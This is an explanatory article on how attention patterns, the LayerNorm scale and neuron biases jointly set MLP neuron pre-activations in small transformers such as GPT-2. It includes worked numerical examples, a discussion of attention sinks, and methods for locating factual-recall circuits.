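# How attention patterns determine which MLP neurons activate in small transformers

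## How attention feeds a neuron

A transformer is the type of neural network used in almost all current language models. At each point in a text, it computes the probability of every possible next word or word fragment. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which copy information from earlier points in the text to later ones, and feed-forward layers, which then process the information at each point. Most researchers call the feed-forward layers MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). An MLP contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, and only some of them activate on any given text.

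Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. One basic question is why a particular neuron activates on one text but not another. This depends partly on the preceding attention step, which sets the proportions of the mixture the neuron receives. Changing those proportions can be enough to deactivate the neuron. In a small transformer, one short formula describes this whole dependence.

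### Tokens and the residual stream

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model stores a learned vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and each position in the text starts out with the embedding of its token. In GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use heavily, an embedding is a list of 768 numbers. An embedding doesn't depend on where its token appears in the text, so GPT-2 adds a second learned vector for the position. Many newer models instead encode position inside the attention computation.

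Every later layer adds its output to the vector already at a position, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the residual stream does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added, so a researcher can separate it into those terms and examine what each one contributed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still presents the transformer this way.

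### Where a head attends and what it copies

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. At the current position n, a head gives each position i up to n an attention score. It multiplies the vector at n by one learned matrix to get a "query" and the vector at i by another to get a "key". The score is the dot product of the query and the key (the sum of the products of their matching entries), divided by the square root of the number of entries in each. Positions later than n get a score of minus infinity, so no information can reach n from text that the model still has to predict.

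The softmax function turns scores into attention weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

aᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σₖ exp(scoreₖ)

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so each one is a share of a fixed total. A token's share can shrink because its own score fell or because another token's score rose. A head's attention pattern is the set of all its weights on a given prompt.

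A third matrix turns the vector at each source position into a "value". The head averages these values using the attention weights, and a fourth matrix maps the average back to the width of the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues observed that the two halves of this procedure can be separated. The query and key matrices determine where the head attends, while the value and output matrices, which can be multiplied into a single matrix, determine what it copies from the tokens it attends to. Their thought experiment is to run a model twice, recording the attention patterns the first time and holding them fixed the second time. In a model with only attention layers, ignoring normalization, the second run is a linear function of the tokens, because all the nonlinearity is in the patterns. They also showed that each head adds its output to the residual stream independently of the others. This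 is hard to see in the usual textbook description, which stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix.

Since the attention weights must sum to 1, a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Elhage and colleagues noticed that heads sometimes use certain tokens as a resting position, and that the value vectors there are small. Such a sink token, often the first in the text, receives attention but adds little to the head's output.

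### The neuron and its normalized input

The MLP comes after attention and has 3,072 neurons per layer in GPT-2 small. Each neuron has one vector of input weights and one of output weights. Its pre-activation is the dot product of its input weights with the normalized residual stream at a given position, plus a learned bias. A nonlinear function converts the pre-activation into the activation. The layer then multiplies the neuron's output weights by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream at that position.

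The original transformer used the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A ReLU neuron is therefore either on or off. GPT-2 uses the GELU, which *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines as x times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The GELU is a smooth curve that is close to x for large positive inputs, close to zero for large negative ones, and slightly below zero for mildly negative ones. So a GELU neuron with a mildly negative pre-activation still adds a little of its output vector, with the sign reversed.

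The MLP works on each position separately. In Vaswani and colleagues' transformer, it applies the same weights at every position, and its only input at position n is the vector at n. If each word in "White House" and "Opera House" is one token, then without attention the vector at "House" would be the same in both phrases, and every neuron there would respond identically. Any difference that the first word makes to a neuron at "House" must therefore come through an attention head.

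GPT-style models apply LayerNorm to the residual stream vector just before each layer, whereas the original design normalized after each layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. (RMSNorm, a common variant, leaves out the subtraction.) The subtraction, gain and offset are fixed operations, so one can fold them into the neuron's weights and bias ahead of time. The division can't be folded in because the divisor changes with the vector, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. The divisor is called the LayerNorm scale below.

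### The pre-activation formula

Take a model with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer, and fix a neuron and a position n. After attention, the residual stream at n holds the embedding at n plus, for every head and every visible position, an attention weight times the vector that the head copies from there. The neuron takes the dot product of this total with its input weights. A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so the total splits into one number per ingredient:

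z = ( o + Σₕ Σᵢ aₕᵢ · cₕᵢ ) / s + b

| Symbol | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| z | the neuron's pre-activation at position n | everything below |
| o | own-token term: input weights times the embedding at n | the weights and the current token |
| aₕᵢ | attention weight of head h on position i | the weights and all visible tokens |
| cₕᵢ | token contribution: what the token at i would add through head h if it received all of that head's attention, before normalization | the weights and the token at i |
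| s | LayerNorm scale at n | the weights and all visible tokens |
| b | bias, with the foldable part of LayerNorm included | the weights alone |

Elhage and colleagues omit the scale and the bias from this expression. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, writes out the attention part with the scale and uses this to find neurons in GPT-2 small that respond to the general character of a text.

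The formula is useful because it separates what depends only on the model's weights from what depends on the prompt. Only the attention weights and the scale require a prompt. The bias is a constant, and the own-token term and the token contributions are lookup tables indexed by token (and by position, in models that add position vectors). A researcher can fill in these tables before running the model on any text. For GPT-2 small's first layer, with 12 heads and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are about 600,000 token contributions per neuron at any one position. The attention layer also has a LayerNorm, but in the first layer one can apply it to each embedding in advance.

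Because a head's weights sum to 1, its inner sum is a weighted average of token contributions and lies between the smallest and largest contributions in the context. For the same reason, if the value computation includes a learned bias, that bias adds the same amount whatever the attention pattern, so it can be counted as part of the own-token term. The current token can contribute both directly through o and through any head that attends to its own position.

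The scale makes each ingredient's effect depend on all the others. A token that adds nothing to this particular neuron can still lengthen the residual vector, which raises s and shrinks the effect of the rest. How much this matters depends on the use. Gibson treats the scale in GPT-2 small's first layer as a function of the position and the current token, since it varies little once those two are fixed. Baroni and colleagues replaced the scale with a constant throughout all four sizes of GPT-2. They did this one normalization step at a time, with fine-tuning in between, because removing all the steps at once ruined the model. The largest version ended up with a prediction loss of 2.40 on a filtered test set, against 2.37 for the original. This is good evidence that a GPT-2 model can work without a varying scale, but weaker evidence that one may ignore the scale in a model that still has it.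 When the same group removed each head's output just before the final prediction in the unmodified GPT-2 small, an estimate that held the scale fixed differed from the true effect by an average of 49% of the effect's size.

### A worked example

Suppose the model has a single head, which divides its attention at the current position among three earlier tokens: A, B and a sink token. The neuron has an own-token term of 0.2 and a bias of −0.5, and the scale is 1.

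| | Token contribution | First pattern | Swapped pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | −1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Sink token | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pre-activation | | 0.6 | −0.3 |

Under the first pattern, A adds 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, B adds 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3, and the sink token adds nothing. The own-token term brings the total to 1.1. Dividing by 1 and adding the bias gives 0.6, so the neuron fires.

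If we swap the attention weights on A and B, A adds 0.6 and B adds −0.6, so they cancel. That leaves the own-token term of 0.2, which the bias lowers to −0.3. A ReLU neuron then outputs zero. A GELU neuron's activation falls from about 0.44 to about −0.11, so it writes a small negative multiple of its output vector.

The two cases have the same prompt tokens and neuron weights, and differ only in whether A or B gets more attention. A small change in attention scores is enough to reverse this. A's score is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) higher than B's under the first pattern and 0.69 lower under the second. If the sink token keeps its 0.1, the neuron fires whenever A receives more than 0.4 of the attention. Shifting attention from A and B to the sink token, while keeping the ratio between A and B the same, would also lower the pre-activation.

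The scale can also determine whether the neuron activates. In the example, a scale of 2.5 gives the first pattern a pre-activation of 1.1 / 2.5 − 0.5 = −0.06, so the neuron becomes inactive even though attention has not changed. This can happen only because the neuron has a bias. Without one, the scale would change the size of the pre-activation but not its sign.

### What changes with depth

The lookup tables no longer work in a deeper model. By the second layer, the vector at each source position includes the token's embedding, what the first layer's heads copied there, and what the first layer's neurons added. A second-layer head that attends to "House" can therefore carry information about "White", even if it gives "White" no attention. Each position's contribution depends on the whole text up to that position, and so does the vector at the current position, which replaces the own-token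 term.

The attention pattern also changes, because queries and keys now come from these enriched vectors. The standard example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models without MLPs. A first-layer head copies information about each token to the position after it. A second-layer head uses this information in its keys, so it attends to the token that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current token. It then raises the probability that the same token will come next, even in repeated sequences of random tokens. The second head's pattern shows where it attends, but explaining why requires looking at the first-layer head as well.

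The formula keeps the same form at any depth. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, write the pre-activation as a sum over everything upstream: the embeddings, every dimension of every earlier attention output, and every earlier neuron. Each component contributes its current activity times its alignment with the neuron's input weights. They then divide the sum by the scale and add a bias. The activities depend on the prompt, while the alignments depend only on the weights, and most of them are close to zero.

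They tested how many of these components a neuron needs, in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Alibaba's 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. For each neuron, they ranked the upstream components by alignment and by how much their activity varies, kept the embeddings and the top few per cent of components, and set the rest to their average values. With 10% of the components left, the pre-activations still tracked the true ones closely. In most layers, even 5% was enough to tell active from inactive neurons with high accuracy. A small set of components is therefore enough, though a different small set might work as well.

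In the first layer, keeping only 1% of the components did little damage, because the token and position embeddings account for most of the pre-activation. So for the typical first-layer neuron, the own-token term seems to matter more than any head's contribution. These results are averages over all the neurons in a layer, and a minority could still depend heavily on context.

Many newer models also have a gated MLP, in which each neuron takes two dot products with the residual stream and multiplies one by a nonlinear function of the other. The formula applies to each dot product separately.

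### The MLP as a key-value memory

Researchers often describe an MLP as a key-value memory with one entry per neuron, an idea from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). A neuron's input weights are the key, a pattern to compare with the current vector. Its output weights are the value, and the better the key matches, the more of the value the layer adds to its output. Many neurons respond at once. In the 16-layer model studied in the paper, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and the layer's output was the sum of their contributions.

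An MLP's keys and values are easily confused with those of attention, but they are fixed weights, whereas attention computes its keys and values from each text. Attention also passes its scores through a softmax, which gives the weights a fixed total, so a larger weight on one token leaves less for the others. An MLP has no such step, so one neuron can fire strongly without reducing the activations of others.

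To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues picked 160 neurons at random and collected the 25 passages that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these passages. They found at least one for every neuron, and between 65% and 80% of the passages fitted some pattern. In the lower layers, the passages often shared only their last word. One first-layer neuron responded to texts ending in "substitutes", a response the own-token term could produce alone. A top-layer neuron responded to passages about television shows that had no particular word in common, which requires information from elsewhere in the text. Consistent with this, deleting the last token of a passage changed the activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones. However, only one person annotated each neuron, and the 25 strongest passages reveal little about what a neuron does when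 it fires weakly.

On this view, a model can hold the right entry and still fail to use it if the incoming vector does not match the key. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, report something close to this in Meta's Llama 3 models. They posed the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found that the models used a common set of neurons for all three. Where a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. Because the copied activations came from a run that had reached the right answer, the experiment shows that these neurons can deliver the answer, but not which earlier step went wrong.

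The evidence for the value half of the comparison is weaker. Geva and colleagues proposed that a value represents the words likely to follow the key's pattern. They checked whether each value's highest-scoring word was the actual next word in the passage that most activated its key. In the lower ten layers, the words almost never matched. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5% of neurons, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still low.

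Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, offer a different account of what most values do. They compared each neuron's output vector with the residual stream direction that activates it. In the 405-million-parameter models they trained, the two pointed in broadly opposite directions for 83% of neurons, compared with half before training. Most neurons therefore partly cancel the signal that activated them. Few neurons had a visible effect on the predicted next word, and most acted by changing the input to neurons in later layers.

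## Whether relative or absolute attention weights matter

In the worked example, swapping the attention weights on A and B changed the ratio between them. Moving attention from both to the sink token shrinks both weights but keeps their ratio. A neuron can respond to the ratio, the size of the attention weights, or both, depending on its own weights.

The relative weight of two tokens is the ratio between their attention weights. The softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum, so the sum cancels:

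a_A / a_B = exp(score_A − score_B)

Only the difference between the two scores matters here. Other tokens can appear, disappear or change their scores without affecting the ratio.

The absolute weight of A, a_A, depends on every visible token through the softmax denominator. Each extra token lowers it at least slightly, even if A's score stays the same. Gibson writes each weight in GPT-2 small's first layer as a positional factor times a token factor, divided by this denominator. In some heads, the denominator barely changes between texts of the same kind.

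The effects of relative and absolute attention weights can be separated only when at least three tokens are visible. With two tokens, the weights sum to 1, so a ratio of 2:1 means weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and neither the ratio nor the sizes can change alone. With a third token, the first two weights can both shrink while their ratio stays the same.

### Changing the size at a fixed ratio

Take the worked example again, with contributions of 2 from A, −1 from B and 0 from the sink token, an own-token term of 0.2, a bias of −0.5 and a scale of 1. Keep the ratio between A and B at 2:1, and let m be the total weight that the two receive together. A then gets 2m/3 and B gets m/3, so the pre-activation is

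z = 2 × 2m/3 − m/3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = m − 0.3

The neuron fires only if A and B together receive more than 30% of the attention. At 90% the pre-activation is 0.6, as before. At 20% it is −0.1, although A still gets twice as much attention as B.

Other ratios have other thresholds:

| Ratio of A to B | Average contribution of the pair | Total weight needed to fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1:2 | 0 | never fires |
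| 4:5 | 0.33 | above 0.9 |
| 1:1 | 0.5 | above 0.6 |
| 2:1 | 1 | above 0.3 |
| 5:1 | 1.5 | above 0.2 |
| A alone | 2 | above 0.15 |

A more favourable ratio of attention weights can make up for a smaller total, within limits. At a ratio of 1:2, the contributions of A and B cancel, so the total has no effect.

The same split works for any number of tokens. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write a head's output as the product of two factors. The first is m, which is one minus the sink's weight. The second is the mixture the head would copy if the other tokens shared all the attention in their existing proportions, so it depends only on the ratios between their weights. This is exact if the sink's value vector is zero. They also show that m is a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), where x is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other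 tokens' scores, minus the sink's score. The head therefore has something close to an on/off switch, controlled by the sink's score relative to the other tokens' scores.

In the example, raising the sink's score by 3.04 multiplies its exponential by 21 and lowers m from 0.9 to the threshold of 0.3. Adding 20 more tokens that have the same score as the sink and contribute nothing would have the same effect, so a neuron of this kind can stop activating just because the text got longer. m also rises with the number of relevant tokens, and in some of the counting transformers described later, the beginning-of-sequence token serves as the fixed reference for this increase.

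### Whether real sink tokens contribute nothing

In many language models, the first token comes close to the ideal sink. Fu and colleagues found that its value vector was consistently near zero in length in several models with ordinary softmax attention, and that setting it to exactly zero hardly affected performance. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has a purer sink, a learned number in the softmax denominator that takes up attention but has no value vector. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next instead multiplies each head's output by a gate.

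Fu and colleagues averaged m, or the explicit gate, over many tokens for every head in Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next. In all three models, some heads had high averages and many had very low ones. A head with a low average may have large ratios between its attention weights and still affect few neurons.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives a reason for models to learn sinks. The paper considers a task in which the model should act only at certain trigger tokens. To bring its error on this task close to zero, a one-layer softmax attention model must put nearly all its attention on the beginning-of-sequence token at every non-trigger position. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights needn't sum to 1, can solve the same task without a sink.

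Experiments that relax the sum-to-one rule support the same conclusion. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), adding 1 to the softmax denominator cut the attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3%. The added 1 acts like an extra token with a score of zero and no value vector. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) uses this modified softmax to shrink the total contribution of the real tokens without changing their relative weights.

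*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that sinks mainly rescale the other tokens' contributions and add little themselves. Giving a 2-billion-parameter model an explicit gate for this rescaling slightly lowered its final training loss, from 1.964 to 1.957. Models seem to benefit from being able to adjust the size of a head's output, whichever mechanism they use.

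A token that receives high attention can still have a value vector of ordinary length. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink, or token that draws high attention, in vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. In one large model, the sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Many of those in the deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector at every position. Interventions confirmed the difference. Zeroing the value vector of a sink of the first kind had little effect, but giving it an ordinary value vector or blocking attention to it disrupted the model. For the second kind, the model was sensitive to losing the sink's contribution.

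A sink with a non-negligible value vector contributes to a neuron's pre-activation like any other token. If the sink in the example contributed 1 instead of 0, the pre-activation at a ratio of 2:1 would be m + (1 − m) − 0.3 = 0.7 for any m. Researchers should therefore check the sink's contribution to the particular neuron before interpreting m. This contribution is usually small if the value vector is short, but even a long value vector contributes nothing to a neuron whose input weights are orthogonal to what the head copies from the sink.

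### When only the ratio counts

Normalization can remove the effect of size altogether. Suppose that the vector entering LayerNorm consists only of one head's output, with no embedding and no bias added beforehand. This vector is m times the mixture that A and B would produce if they shared all the attention. Multiplying a vector by m multiplies both its deviations from the mean and its standard deviation by m, so m cancels when LayerNorm divides one by the other. The neuron receives the same input whether A and B get 90% of the attention or 3%. Its own bias comes after the normalization and makes no difference to this. (In practice, LayerNorm adds a tiny constant to the divisor, so the cancellation fails when m is very close to zero.)

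A weaker condition is enough if we ask only whether a ReLU neuron fires. The embedding can stay in the vector, as long as the neuron has no own-token term and no bias. Its pre-activation is then m times the average contribution of A and B, divided by the scale. Since m and the scale are both positive, the sign depends only on the ratio of A's attention to B's, though the total still affects how strongly the neuron fires. With the contributions from the example, it fires whenever A gets more than half as much attention as B.

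A standard transformer violates these conditions in several places:

- **The residual path.** The embedding at the current position has its own length, which does not shrink when m does. Suppose it is at right angles to the head's mixture and equally long, and the neuron ignores it. Measure the scale by the length of the whole vector, and let the average contribution be 1. Lowering m from 0.9 to 0.3 then lowers the pre-activation from 0.67 to 0.29. With an embedding only a tenth as long, it would fall from 0.99 to 0.95.
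- **Biases.** A bias in the attention layer adds a constant vector before the normalization, with the same effect as an embedding. A bias in the neuron matters once anything else has stopped m from cancelling, because the neuron then needs a certain amount of input to fire.
- **Other heads.** Each head has its own total. Lowering one of them changes the proportions among the heads, and normalization preserves those proportions.

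Large models are probably even further from the ideal case. Qiu and colleagues found that a few fixed dimensions of the residual stream have very large values for almost every token. The learned gains applied after normalization are tiny for these dimensions, in one case 0.006 compared with an average of about 1. These dimensions therefore enlarge the divisor but contribute little to the neurons' inputs. If they account for most of the divisor, changing m barely changes it, and the pre-activation is close to a straight-line function of m.

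Some architectures normalize the attention layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the open OLMo 2 models, describes a design that applies RMSNorm to this output instead of the layer's input. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B as models that normalize both. This normalization acts on the heads' combined output, so it removes only a scaling factor common to all of them. If every head moved half of its remaining attention to an empty sink, the normalized output would stay the same, but if only one head did so, its part of the output would shrink and the other heads' parts would grow.

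Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, went further and normalized each head separately. In a model like this, m cancels within every head that has an empty sink. They trained 152-million-parameter models from scratch, and sinks largely disappeared. The average validation loss over four runs was 2.742, compared with 2.781 for the standard design. If sinks serve to control size, they should disappear, because the normalization undoes their effect. Li and colleagues argue instead that the first token becomes a sink because it can attend only to itself, so it never goes through the averaging that makes other tokens' vectors less variable. Normalizing each head also removes this difference, so the result fits both explanations. It does suggest that small models can do without sinks as a way of controlling size.

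Even normalizing each head's output doesn't necessarily remove the effect of size. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) analyses heads in Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, two designs that keep a running memory of the text instead of using a softmax. If the sink has a nonzero value, a normalized head output is approximately a fixed vector plus the remaining content divided by the size of the sink's part. When the content is a tenth as long as the sink's part, the error in this approximation is about 0.5% of the output's length. The content's size therefore still matters relative to the sink's part, just as it matters relative to the embedding in the residual stream. The same is true of a softmax head whose sink has a nonzero value vector, because the output mixes that vector with the other tokens' values in the proportion (1 − m) to m, and normalization doesn't change this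 proportion.

### What one neuron cannot do with fixed weights

So far, m and the ratio have been free to vary. Many explanations of factual recall start with the simpler assumption that a head always gives the previous token the same weight and the neuron adds up what it receives. This assumption imposes a strict limit. The argument for the limit, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is given below, followed by a way around it. Both are derivations about idealized neurons, not findings about trained models.

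Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. Suppose that each name is two tokens and that we want a neuron at the surname to fire for both players. With fixed attention weights, the first name adds some number f, which depends only on the first name. The surname adds some number g, which includes its own-token term and anything a head copies from the surname's own position. The neuron fires if the sum exceeds a threshold t. It must therefore satisfy two inequalities:

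f(Michael) + g(Jordan) > t

f(Tim) + g(Duncan) > t

Adding them and regrouping the terms gives

[f(Tim) + g(Jordan)] + [f(Michael) + g(Duncan)] > 2t

Two numbers that add up to more than 2t cannot both be t or less, so the neuron must also fire on Tim Jordan, Michael Duncan, or both. Adding heads doesn't help, because with fixed weights they only change the functions f and g. The same limit applies to any two pairs of tokens that a neuron should fire on without also firing on the mixed pairs.

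One neuron could still separate the right pairs from the wrong ones if the LayerNorm scale varies and the right pairs happen to produce shorter residual vectors. The neuron's bias then acts as a threshold that grows with the scale, so different pairs can have different thresholds. A neuron without a bias can't separate the pairs this way.

The limit applies to a single neuron, not to a whole MLP. Google DeepMind's post gives ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1) as an example of a neuron that detects one combination, where each "is" term equals 1 if the token is present and 0 otherwise. A second neuron can detect Tim Duncan in the same way, and both can write "basketball" to the residual stream. Fixed attention weights therefore needn't prevent a model from storing facts, and in the one-layer transformers discussed later, uniform attention does as well as learned attention. With fixed weights,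 however, the neurons alone must recognize the combinations.

### How attention can get around the limit

The proof fails if the attention weight on the first name depends on the surname. A head can produce this dependence because it computes the score from the surname's query and the first name's key. In one example, every first name contributes 1 to the neuron, every surname contributes 0, and the threshold is 0.5. The surname's own position gets a score of 0, and the first name gets +2.2 in the right pairs and −2.2 in the wrong ones.

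Queries and keys with a single entry are enough to produce these scores. Each score below is the product of the surname's query and the first name's key:

| | Michael (key 2.2) | Tim (key −2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Jordan (query 1)** | score 2.2, weight 0.9: fires | score −2.2, weight 0.1: silent |
| **Duncan (query −1)** | score −2.2, weight 0.1: silent | score 2.2, weight 0.9: fires |

The neuron's input equals the attention weight on the first name, so it is about 0.9 for the real players and 0.1 for the mixed names. One neuron now separates all four cases. In this construction, the query and key weights store which names belong together, and the neuron only applies a threshold. A score that depended only on the first name would not be enough, because the first name's total effect would again be a function f of that name.

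Attention layers can store facts even without an MLP. In *Paying Attention to Facts*, Wong (2025) studied this in single attention layers trained on random databases and distinguished the role of the query and key weights from that of the value and output weights.

When only a first name and a surname are visible, we can't tell whether the neuron responds to relative or absolute weight. Adding neutral tokens, which have a score of 0 and contribute nothing, distinguishes the two. With eight of them, the first name in a right pair still receives slightly more than half of the attention. With nine, its weight drops to 0.47 and the neuron doesn't activate for Michael Jordan, even though the first name still gets nine times as much attention as the surname. This version of the neuron therefore responds to absolute weight, which makes it fail in longer texts.

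The neuron depends on relative weight instead if the head copies a contribution of −1 from the surname's position and the threshold is zero. The pre-activation is then proportional to the weight on the first name minus the weight on the surname, which is positive for the right pairs and negative for the wrong ones. Extra neutral tokens still weaken the response, but they don't change its sign. A neuron needs contributions of opposite sign and a threshold near zero to respond to a ratio like this. A large negative bias makes it depend on absolute weight.

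### Two interventions that would separate them

A researcher can test whether a trained neuron responds to relative or absolute attention weights by overwriting a head's attention pattern while the model runs and recording the neuron's pre-activation.

The first intervention adds a constant to the sink's score, which changes the total weight on the other tokens, m, but keeps the ratios between them fixed. If the neuron stops firing at some value of m, absolute weight matters. If it keeps firing until m is almost zero, only the ratio matters for whether it fires. The sink's contribution to the neuron should be close to zero, because otherwise changing the sink's weight also changes the neuron's input directly.

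The second intervention moves weight between A and B, which changes their ratio but keeps their total fixed. In the worked example, moving 0.1 from A to B lowers the pre-activation by 0.3. Ignoring any change in the scale, this change is proportional to the difference between the two contributions. If A and B contribute equally, the neuron responds only to their total.

Many neurons presumably respond to both the ratio of the attention weights and their total. Which matters more then depends partly on how much each varies across real prompts, since a neuron can be very sensitive to something that hardly ever changes.

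The best place to measure is the MLP directly after the head. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers tend to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, and reverse more when that layer writes more. A neuron several layers later could therefore appear insensitive to m only because the layers in between compensated. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so it is a convenient model for this test.

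Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroTuning*, come closest to the first intervention. They multiplied the first token's attention weight by a chosen factor and rescaled all the weights to sum to 1, which preserves the proportions among the other tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, sentiment classification improved with more attention on the first token, whereas reading comprehension and logic questions improved with less. When they chose the heads and the factor using labelled examples, average accuracy on seven classification tasks rose by about 12 percentage points, from 60%. Changing the total weight on the other tokens therefore affects a model's answers. But they measured accuracy rather than the activations of individual neurons, and they changed many layers at once. Changes in earlier layers alter the inputs to later ones, which changes the attention scores there, so the ratios among the other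 tokens do not stay fixed in the later layers.

In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) measured neuron activations after inserting long runs of slashes or similar tokens before a question, which reduced the attention on the original tokens. They describe the effect as multiplying a head's output by a factor and adding a small constant from the inserted tokens. In three models, this left fewer first-layer MLP activations close to zero and made more of them large. The formula allows this even though attention to the real text fell, because a smaller attention output can lower the LayerNorm scale and so amplify everything else. The test is less clean than changing the sink's score, because the inserted tokens add their own contribution and move the question further from the text before it, which can change the scores. Shi and colleagues report the distribution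 of all activations, so their results don't show which neurons crossed a threshold or why.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a neuron in GPT-2 small's last layer that makes the model less confident during repeated text. They forced induction heads in the middle layers to put all their attention on the first token. Doing this to one head substantially lowered the neuron's average activation, and doing it to two more brought the activation close to its level before the repetition began. This shows that the heads' attention affects the neuron, but not whether relative or absolute weights matter, because moving all the attention to the first token removes both the total weight on the other tokens and the ratios between their weights.

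Methods that raise the attention on tokens chosen as important, such as Post-hoc Attention Steering, usually change the ratios and the total together. No published experiment seems to change the ratio while holding the total fixed, or to lower the total step by step at a fixed ratio while recording a particular neuron, though such experiments may exist. For now, the argument that any particular neuron is sensitive to relative or absolute attention weight rests mainly on the neuron's own weights and the formula.

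## How these circuits are identified in factual recall

We can use the formula to explain a neuron's pre-activation once we know which neuron to study and which heads feed it, but neither is obvious in a trained model. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used in much of this research, has 1,200 attention heads and about 307,000 MLP neurons. Researchers first choose prompts that make the model recall a fact, then find the attention and neurons that matter on those prompts, and finally test whether the attention drives the neurons.

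### Choosing the prompts

A factual prompt names a subject and a relation and stops just before the answer, as in "The Colosseum is in the country of". The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers prefer single-token answers because they can then measure how much an intervention helps or hurts with one logit or probability. For longer answers, they can use only the first token. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, counted "Wash" as the answer when the full answer was "Washington".

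They took their prompts from the CounterFact dataset and kept only those the model completed correctly, about 1,200 each for GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Their results therefore describe successful recall, and a model may do something different when it gets a fact wrong. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, were more lenient, accepting a prompt if the right answer had one of the ten highest logits. They wrote their prompts by hand and put "Fact:" in front of each, which slightly improved the model's performance.

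Some methods also need a second prompt with a different answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, built 145 prompt pairs like "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Both prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens, so each position in one has a counterpart in the other. The usual measure is then the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

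Measuring only the logit difference between two answers can miss part of the circuit. A head that raises the logits of all cities equally adds nothing to the difference between "Paris" and "Rome", although without it the model might not name a city at all. Chughtai and colleagues criticized an earlier circuit study for this omission. They compared the right answer both with other facts about the subject and with answers that fit the relation but belong to other subjects.

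### Finding the attention that matters

An attention edge links a position to an earlier one, and heads can copy information through it. Large attention weights don't reliably identify the important edges, because a head can attend strongly to a sink token that carries no information.

Important information can also travel along edges with small attention weights. The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* describes a toy model that reads one bit from a numbered memory cell. Flipping the bit in the right cell changed the output about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time, so the model was clearly reading the right cell. Yet when the memory was large, the final position put little attention weight on that cell for most addresses, because the computation involved several heads and layers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention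 Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how researchers moved from visualizing attention to intervening on it to answer causal questions like this one.

Geva and colleagues introduced one such intervention, called attention knockout. In every head of a layer, they set the last position's attention scores for a chosen group of earlier positions to minus infinity, so the softmax gave those positions zero weight. They did this across a window of neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Then they moved the window through the model and recorded how much the probability of the right answer fell.

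Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. Information about the relation thus reaches the last position before information about the subject. The order was the same when the relation came first in the sentence.

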